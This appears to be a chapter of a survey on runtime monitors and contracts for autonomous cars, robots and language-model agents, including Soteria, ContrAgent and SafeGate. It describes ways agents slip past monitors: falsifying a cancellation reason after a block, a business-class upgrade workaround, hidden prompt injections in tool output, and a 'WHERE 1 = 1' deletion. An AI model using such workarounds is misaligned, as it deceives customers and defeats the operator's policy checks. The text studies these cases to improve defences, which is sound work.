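Most drives with violations ended without a crash, so Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause of the 62 crashes only in the unbroken series of dangerous moments that led up to each one. In 57 crashes, the car failed to brake at some dangerous moment, and in 51 of these both perception and control had broken their contracts. In two others, only perception had. When they split control into planner and decision, they found that the planner often overestimated the free distance even though perception had detected the other car, particularly when that car was only partly in the lane. In other cases the planner indicated danger, but the car did not brake.

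In the remaining three crashes, the car had satisfied all its contracts. Another car changing lanes hit it from behind and pushed it forward, which the test for frontal crashes wrongly counted as one. The proof rules out crashes in which no contract is broken, so these cases pointed to an error in how the researchers had transferred the contracts to the simulator.

The counts show which component broke a contract, but not whether keeping it would have prevented the crash. The three crashes in which the car was pushed from behind by another had no final dangerous series, because no car counted as being ahead. The car was in a safe state at some point in the series in only one of the remaining 59 crashes. In the other 58, when the danger began, it was already too close to the car in front to be sure of stopping in time. Braking might still have helped, since the car in front was usually moving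 too, but the contracts don't show whether it would have.

The proof relies on the assumption that the state never jumps from safe and not dangerous to unsafe in a single step. Goyal and colleagues added this assumption after the model checker found a counterexample to the original contracts. Other cars broke it in 146 of the 288 drives, mostly by cutting in too closely. The researchers conclude that their assumptions about the environment are correct, because none of them failed during the dangerous series before a crash. But this assumption applies only to moments that are not yet dangerous, so it could not fail during that series, which begins just after the cut-in.

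The contracts also exclude cars more than 20 metres away, because InterFuser does not detect them. At a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², stopping takes more than 20 metres from any speed above 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). On a highway, a stationary car can therefore already be too close to stop for when the contracts first include it.

The perception contract compares estimated positions with the true positions, which only a simulator can supply. On a real road, a monitor could check the decision contract, which needs only the planner's output, the speed and the brake command.

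### Monitors generated from contracts

Writing a monitor by hand for every contract takes time and can introduce errors. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this work for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. Engineers write each node's assumption and guarantee in a contract language and state which channels its inputs and outputs use. A tool called VANDA turns the guarantees into monitors. Each monitor is a node that reads the relevant messages and publishes a warning if one violates the contract. The main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance if the radiation is too high.

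VANDA does not check assumptions at runtime. Before deployment, engineers have to prove that each node's assumption follows from the guarantees of the nodes that supply its input. If an input violates the assumption, a supplier has broken its own guarantee, and that supplier's monitor detects this, so checking the same messages again would only slow the robot down.

This argument does not cover assumptions about the surroundings, since no node guarantees them. The rover's localization node, for example, guarantees only that it will output its own position estimate. If wheel slip makes the estimate wrong, the node still meets its guarantee, and the first warning may come from a later node that is working correctly. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need explicit assumption monitors, and they plan to introduce verdicts that separate the two kinds of failure.

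The contracts also specify that a node *eventually* produces a suitable output. The generated monitors can reject a bad message, but without a deadline they cannot report that a message will never come.

### Verifying a certificate during operation

A contract may also assume that a proof is valid. Developers can train a network to act as a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region the system never leaves, but the proof holds only if the network meets the certificate's conditions everywhere. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check these conditions only where the system might go next.

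Checking a certificate only along the system's path takes much less computation than checking it across the whole state space. If a check needs 100 points in each dimension, a six-dimensional space needs 100<sup>6</sup> points, or a trillion, while a single path needs about 100. The future path is uncertain, so the monitor calculates every state the system could reach within a short time and verifies the certificate for all of them. This calculation requires the range of possible commands but no access to the controller, so it also works with a learned controller.

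The check has to look far enough ahead for the fallback controller to act. Let ε be the time between two observations and *h* the time the fallback needs. A check that starts at one observation may finish just before the next, and the system relies on its result until the next check finishes, up to another ε later. The fallback still needs *h* after that, so the check must cover 2ε + *h*. For a car that travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, *h* is the 2 seconds it takes to stop, so the check must cover 2.2 seconds.

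The experiments simulate one satellite approaching another. For one certificate network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had found no answer after two hours. The run-time check averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for all the networks tested, while the satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds. But the soundness proof requires every check to finish within ε, which a low average does not guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where there is the least time to respond.

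In tests with 323 starting states, the monitor found a flaw in this certificate in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A longer look-ahead gives the fallback controller more time, but it also covers more states that the satellite would never have reached, so some of the extra warnings are probably unnecessary.

### Responding to an alarm

Ruchkin and colleagues name three responses to an alarm: switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre, and asking a person for help. The chosen response must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the distance sensor is faulty, the car can still brake in a straight line, but it can't safely steer around the lorry.

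An alarm that an assumption has failed may come too late to help. At 10 m/s and ten checks a second, the required distance to the lorry was 11.41 metres on a dry road and 21.82 metres on a wet one. If the alarm about a wet road goes off when the lorry is 15 metres away, the car can no longer stop in time, even though its state was recoverable under the dry-road assumption. The car covers the 10.4 metres between the two limits in just over a second, so the alarm has to come at least that long before the car would reach the dry-road limit.

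A monitor that raises alarms earlier also raises more false ones, and these outnumber the real ones if violations are rare. Suppose an assumption fails on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal trips. In 1,000 trips there will be about ten false alarms and one real one, so if the car stops at every alarm, about ten of its eleven stops will be unnecessary.

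Making the monitors more cautious has a similar drawback. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated their monitors to penalize overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, the product on average no longer overestimated safety at any confidence level, but its calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car on the hill, the error rose from 0.129 to 0.223 and the worst overestimate hardly changed. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warnings rather than for final decisions about safety.

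An early warning can trigger a mild response. If confidence in the grip falls, the car could slow from 10 to 7 m/s, which roughly halves its braking distance and so compensates for losing half the grip. It would stop only if confidence fell much further. A false alarm would then delay the car slightly instead of stopping it.

The planner's contract has to allow for these interventions as well. It assumes that the monitor intervenes only when a proposal would leave the recoverable states, but a false alarm slows or stops the car even when the proposal would stay within them. An assumption monitor that always raises the alarm would satisfy ¬*A* ⇒ *Alarm*, so its contract must also limit how often false alarms occur and how long each one can delay the car.

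## Language-model planners and tool-call monitors

A language model that handles customer requests for an airline is also a planner. It reads a message and proposes calls to software tools. Each call names a tool and gives its exact arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". A monitor between the model and the tools checks each call before the tool runs.

Monitoring tool calls is in some ways easier than monitoring a car. The actions are discrete, and nothing moves while the monitor decides. A blocked call leaves the database unchanged, so doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. But if the agent has cancelled a reservation and not yet issued the refund, stopping leaves the customer worse off than before.

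The rules are harder to obtain. A stopping distance follows from physics, but an airline's rules come from a policy written for human staff, and somebody has to translate that policy into logic before software can check compliance.

### Tools with contracts

A tool's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs (the precondition) and a guarantee about its outputs (the postcondition). For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. The monitor checks that the arguments of each call satisfy the assumption, and the planner relies on the guarantee when it decides what to do next.

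*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) points out that a rule can bind the model more or less tightly. Developers can state a $100 refund limit only in the model's instructions, where no program checks it. They can also have a program check each refund and reject any above $100. Or they can give the model only a tool that cannot pay more than $100, which makes a violation impossible and resembles the limiter behind a car's planner.

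Contracts for single tools can't express rules about order, such as "check that the passenger has not flown yet before cancelling". Those rules need formulas over the trace, which is the whole sequence of calls.

### How Soteria works

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan verified in advance with a monitor that checks every tool call. The system works in five steps.

1. A language model translates the written policy and the tool descriptions into contracts and formulas. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones. This happens once for each domain.
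2. With a model's help, the developers build a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding.
3. For each request, the planner writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan consists of states, tool calls that lead from one state to the next, and conditions that select the next step. It may not contain loops.
4. The program verifier Dafny checks the plan. If a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partially verified one.
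5. The agent follows the plan, and the monitor checks each call before it runs.

The language model has to write each plan in a language with an exact meaning, and Dafny checks that plan, much as a monitor checks a car's emergency trajectory. Nobody therefore has to specify what the model does in general.

### The cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The policy permits this within 24 hours of booking, but only if the customer has not flown any of the flights. The planner proposes this plan:

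1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is at most 24, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

Under the rule about flown flights, every call to the cancellation tool must come after a call to the flown-status tool that named the same reservation and returned *true* (meaning that no flight has been flown).

Dafny checks every path through the plan. It treats tool results as unknown values that satisfy the postconditions, and it records each call in a log that exists only for the proof. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so the formula is false. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool and reports the failed rule to the planner.

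The corrected plan must add the missing call and cancel only if the call returns *true*, because the formula requires that result and the tool might return *false*.

Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck. If the conditions in the third step were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would satisfy neither, and the plan would fail this check. A plan that has no loops and never gets stuck must end. The proof therefore shows that the agent can finish the procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer gets what they asked for, because the plan is allowed to end in a refusal.

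A larger request, such as "cancel my reservation and refund me", combines two sub-plans. The cancellation sub-plan guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the policy forbids cancellation, unchanged. Dafny uses only this contract when it checks the larger plan, as in the one-directional proof rule. The planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The separate proofs could fail to cover a rule that links calls in different sub-plans unless the contracts mention it, but the run-time monitor observes the whole trace.

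At run time, the agent gets the remaining steps as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. In the usual mode, it may deviate from the flowchart. If it tries to cancel without the flown-status check, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, detects that the call would violate the rule, blocks it and names the missing step. If the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent may look it up because no rule forbids it. A strict mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan, so it would block this harmless lookup.

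### Why a failed postcondition ends the run

The monitor checks a tool's result as well as its inputs. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run. Dafny assumed the postcondition when it verified the rest of the plan, so if the postcondition is false, the proof no longer covers the remaining steps. The monitor has already confirmed the precondition, so the fault is in the tool or its contract, and the planner could not fix it by choosing differently.

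*ToolGate* (2026) instead responds to the same event by discarding the result, leaving its own record of the situation unchanged and trying another tool. This helps when several search tools can answer the same question, but it is riskier for a payment because the first tool has already run and may have moved the money.

Aborting doesn't undo the call either. A person has to find out what the tool did. Soteria lets the agent retry after a network timeout, which carries a similar risk, because a payment may have gone through even though the reply was lost. A safe retry needs a contract guaranteeing that repeating the call has no further effect.

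### What the experiments measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline requests, 114 retail requests and 43 longer office and programming tasks from Toolathlon. Four language models served as planners. They compared Soteria with the same models without a monitor, with a monitor that asks a language model to judge each call, and with two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A run counts as successful if it completes the task without violating any formula.

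| Model | Airline: best comparison system / Soteria | Retail: best comparison system / Soteria | Toolathlon: best comparison system / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

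Soteria's advantage ranges from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. It had no violations in any setting (100% conformance), while no other system exceeded 93% conformance.

The monitor enforces the same formulas that define conformance, so the 100% conformance shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the formulas capture the policy. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. Every formula begins "for every call of this kind", so an agent that makes no calls conforms perfectly. AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini reached 93% conformance on Toolathlon, one of two comparison results at that level, with no successful runs.

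The published formulas leave gaps. According to the paper, compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in either case, so the monitor would let the agent pay three delayed passengers $300 instead of $150. Another formula permits any cancellation if the customer has insurance, although the paper's example plan also requires the reason to be health or weather.

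Another case shows how hard it can be to decide what a policy means. Without a monitor, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because business tickets are always eligible for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas seems to forbid it if the agent first makes the required checks. The benchmark gave the run full marks, and since it compares the final databases, its reference solution probably includes the upgrade.

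Soteria also lowered task completion on Toolathlon. Without a monitor, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks and Haiku 16.3%, counting runs with violations. With Soteria, they completed 18.6% and 9.3%.

### Separating the plan's effect from the monitor's

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the share completed without a violation.

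| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, no monitor | 48% / 34% | 52% / 28% |
| Unverified plan | 54% / 44% | 58% / 32% |
| Verified plan | 56% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 54% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 60% / 60% | 62% / 62% |

For Gemini, the monitor raised success by 24 percentage points by removing the violations, while the number of completed tasks stayed the same. On its own, verifying the plan hardly helped either model. Each of the 50 tasks counts for two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

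The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan adds to the monitor. The nearest substitute is AgentSpec, which had success rates of 50% and 36%. But AgentSpec let violations through, even though He and colleagues had translated their formulas into its rules.

The retail tasks give stronger evidence for the plan. Without Soteria, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it used Soteria. A monitor that only blocks calls could hardly have caused this improvement, because the agent had stopped without being blocked.

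The size of the gain is uncertain for the weaker models. He and colleagues repeated the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini five times, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini also cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1, because the planner writes a new plan after each customer message. For Opus on Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

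### Contracts with obligations still pending

Some rules require a later action, such as sending a confirmation after every refund. These are progress properties, so blocking calls can't enforce them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a system whose contracts remain active while an obligation is pending. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of each missing action. If the agent still hasn't acted when the session ends, the contract fails. Soteria instead verifies before the plan starts that every successful path through it includes the required action, and checks again at the end.

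A stricter contract can require the confirmation message to be the agent's next action. The monitor then rejects any other action, but it still cannot make the model send the message.

ContrAgent also checks assumptions about the environment, for example that the authorization service returns valid data. It rejects input that permanently violates an assumption, whereas a shield permits everything once the environment behaves in a way the shield's model doesn't include.

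The main live experiment used 280 customer-service tasks from SOPBench, in seven domains such as banking and healthcare. The benchmark labels which requests the procedure permits, so the test measures the monitor against more than its own formulas. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
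| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

These results come closest to showing what a monitor can do without a verified plan. The monitor hardly reduced the number of completed tasks, perhaps because its messages name the missing step. The exception was healthcare, where completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after the monitor blocked an action. The benchmark also provides its procedures as structured graphs, which spares the developers much of the work of interpreting prose.

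With a weaker model, the instructions alone blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, so its safety did not depend on the model, but task completion with it fell to 68%.

In a separate test on recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts detected only about 75% of the unsafe runs, and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that rate, ContrAgent would have blocked about 69% of the forbidden tasks in the live test rather than 98%. The recorded runs may contain violations that were rare in the live tasks. The paper attributes the missed runs to rules the contracts do not cover, because correcting the most influential observation raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points.

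### Contracts for robots that follow spoken or written commands

Robots add physical hazards that depend on the particular room and person, and no policy document lists these. SafeGate, the system presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks each command before planning begins. It uses a language model to look for physical, psychological, operational and later consequences, considering the command first on its own, then in the given surroundings, and then for the given user. A second stage matches each hazard with a template that people wrote in advance.

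Fixed rules then decide. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. It asks the user if critical information is missing, or if no template covers a hazard. Otherwise it accepts the command and combines the templates into a task safety contract with three parts. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the contract might contain:

- an invariant, which must hold in every state: the lid is on the cup;
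- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the coffee is below 50 °C before the robot hands it over;
- an abort condition, which stops the robot at once: a person is within 20 centimetres while the robot is moving.

SafeGate simulates the plan symbolically and checks the contract in every state, using the Z3 solver. During execution, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions before and after. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt.

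The benchmark has 230 commands. SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones, though its true rate of accepting unsafe commands could still be as high as about 3%. GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe commands, but only 51.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems based on logical constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands.

SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where it should ask for clarification. It asked in 28.3% of these cases, while GPT-4o asked in 91.3%. Obi and colleagues interpret the rest as commands that SafeGate could resolve itself, but say this behaviour needs further work. In 30 simulated household scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every command and RoboGuard accepted 28. A system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result.

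These figures concern only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and the run-time monitor on a real robot, but they give no numbers and report only that the invariants provided a useful shield. The evidence for task safety contracts is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the gate.

### What each monitor takes for granted

The three systems rely on different things to keep their promises.

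| | Soteria | ContrAgent | SafeGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | Any call is allowed for, but the model must fill in facts from the conversation truthfully | The same | It must notice every relevant hazard |
| The tools or the robot | Tools satisfy their contracts | The software reports every call and result faithfully | The robot can halt immediately, and halting is safe |
| The observed state | What a tool reported earlier is still true | Observed values are correct and recognizable | The scene description is right, and nothing dangerous happens during an action |

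The first row matters because the model writes the arguments that the monitor checks. In Soteria's retail formulas, a customer may cancel an order only if the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". If the customer gives another reason and the monitor blocks the call, the model can resubmit it with "no longer needed", and the monitor has no independent source to check that against what the customer meant.

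Soteria's assumption about the observed state can fail if the state changes after it is checked. The cancellation rule accepts a flown-status check from any earlier point in the conversation, even if the flight has departed since. A stricter formula could require a recent check, or the tool could check the status again at the moment of cancellation.

SafeGate's assumptions are the most demanding. If its model misses a hazard, the contract has no condition for the monitor to check. If a child runs in front of the robot during a movement, SafeGate may not detect the child until the movement ends, so the robot still needs a faster, lower-level collision monitor. Halting may also be unsafe, for example when the robot is holding a pan of boiling water.

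### Errors in turning prose into logic

Soteria and ContrAgent both use language models to draft their formulas and people to review them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 90% of generated formulas in one common logic are syntactically valid. But none of the studies it covers achieved a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. If each of Soteria's 24 airline formulas independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would be about an 8% chance that all of them were right.

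*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) finds that language models tend to write simple, incomplete postconditions that constrain only the output. The resulting contract may specify what a tool returns but not when the agent is allowed to use it.

A verifier checks a program only against its specification, so a proof cannot show that the specification matches the author's intention. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) tests the translation from rule to formula by reversing it. One model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and another checks whether the two texts express the same guarantee. *claimcheck* also includes 3,234 examples for measuring how well such tools work.

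In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this kind of back-translation found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 with a judge from another model family. The errors it missed were dropped conditions or wrong objects, in wording close to the original. Soteria's insurance formula similarly omits the reason for the cancellation, and so does the formula's English summary, "insured". Comparing the two would not reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to check the formula against the full policy.

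*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two requirements: coverage, meaning that every rule in the policy has a formula, and faithfulness, meaning that every formula has a rule that justifies it. Back-translation tests faithfulness but can't find a rule that nobody formalized. The paper's test on recorded conversations measures whether the formulas agree with a model's reading of the policy, so it would miss any misreading that the formulas and the model share.

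Software can find contradictions more reliably. ContrAgent tests whether all its contracts can hold at the same time and reports the smallest sets that conflict. Zheng and colleagues recommend further checks on model-written specifications, including whether each one traces back to a requirement and matches the system's behavior. Such checks can show that a set of rules is usable, but people still have to decide whether those rules are the right ones.

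### Harms that no call reveals, and rules that need judgement

A monitor at the tool interface misses harm that happens in the conversation. For example, an agent may wrongly tell a customer that they have no right to a refund without calling any tool. Even a correct set of formulas permits many wrong actions, such as cancelling the wrong one of two eligible reservations. Bensalem and colleagues assign the question of whether a plan matches the user's request to a separate layer.

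A test of ContrAgent measured part of this gap with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that tools return. ContrAgent blocks a call with side effects if its target came from such text and is not among the legitimate targets for the task. On recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious call, for example because they only distracted the agent or changed its answer. In the other 18%, the attacker made the agent use legitimate values for the wrong purpose. The test took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have.

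Rules about what a command does are often implemented as checks for particular words. One of Soteria's database rules requires every deletion to contain the word WHERE, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows. The command "DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1 = 1" satisfies this rule but still deletes every order. Another rule protects production systems by checking for "prod" in system names, so it would miss a production system called "live" and protect a test system called "products".

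Counting violations can also overstate how badly a planner behaves. In ContrAgent's analysis of recorded customer-service runs, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed without a violation in all four attempts was zero. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share rose to 59% in retail, 26% in the airline domain and 19% in telecoms. A single violation rate gives a breach of this formality the same weight as an unauthorized refund.

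Some policies would lose their purpose if they were written as exact rules. "Offer compensation when the delay caused serious inconvenience" leaves the decision to staff because nobody can list all the cases. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language may produce incomplete or wrong rules, and that high-stakes uses still need human oversight. A second language model can judge such cases, but its judgments are not guaranteed to be correct, and on SOPBench the judging model blocked most of the legitimate work.

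Soteria can divide such a decision. A plan may ask the language model to choose suitable flights, subject to a condition that software can test, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier relies on that condition, and the system checks it at run time. For compensation, the monitor could enforce the maximum amount and require a flight-status check, while a person decides whether the inconvenience was serious.
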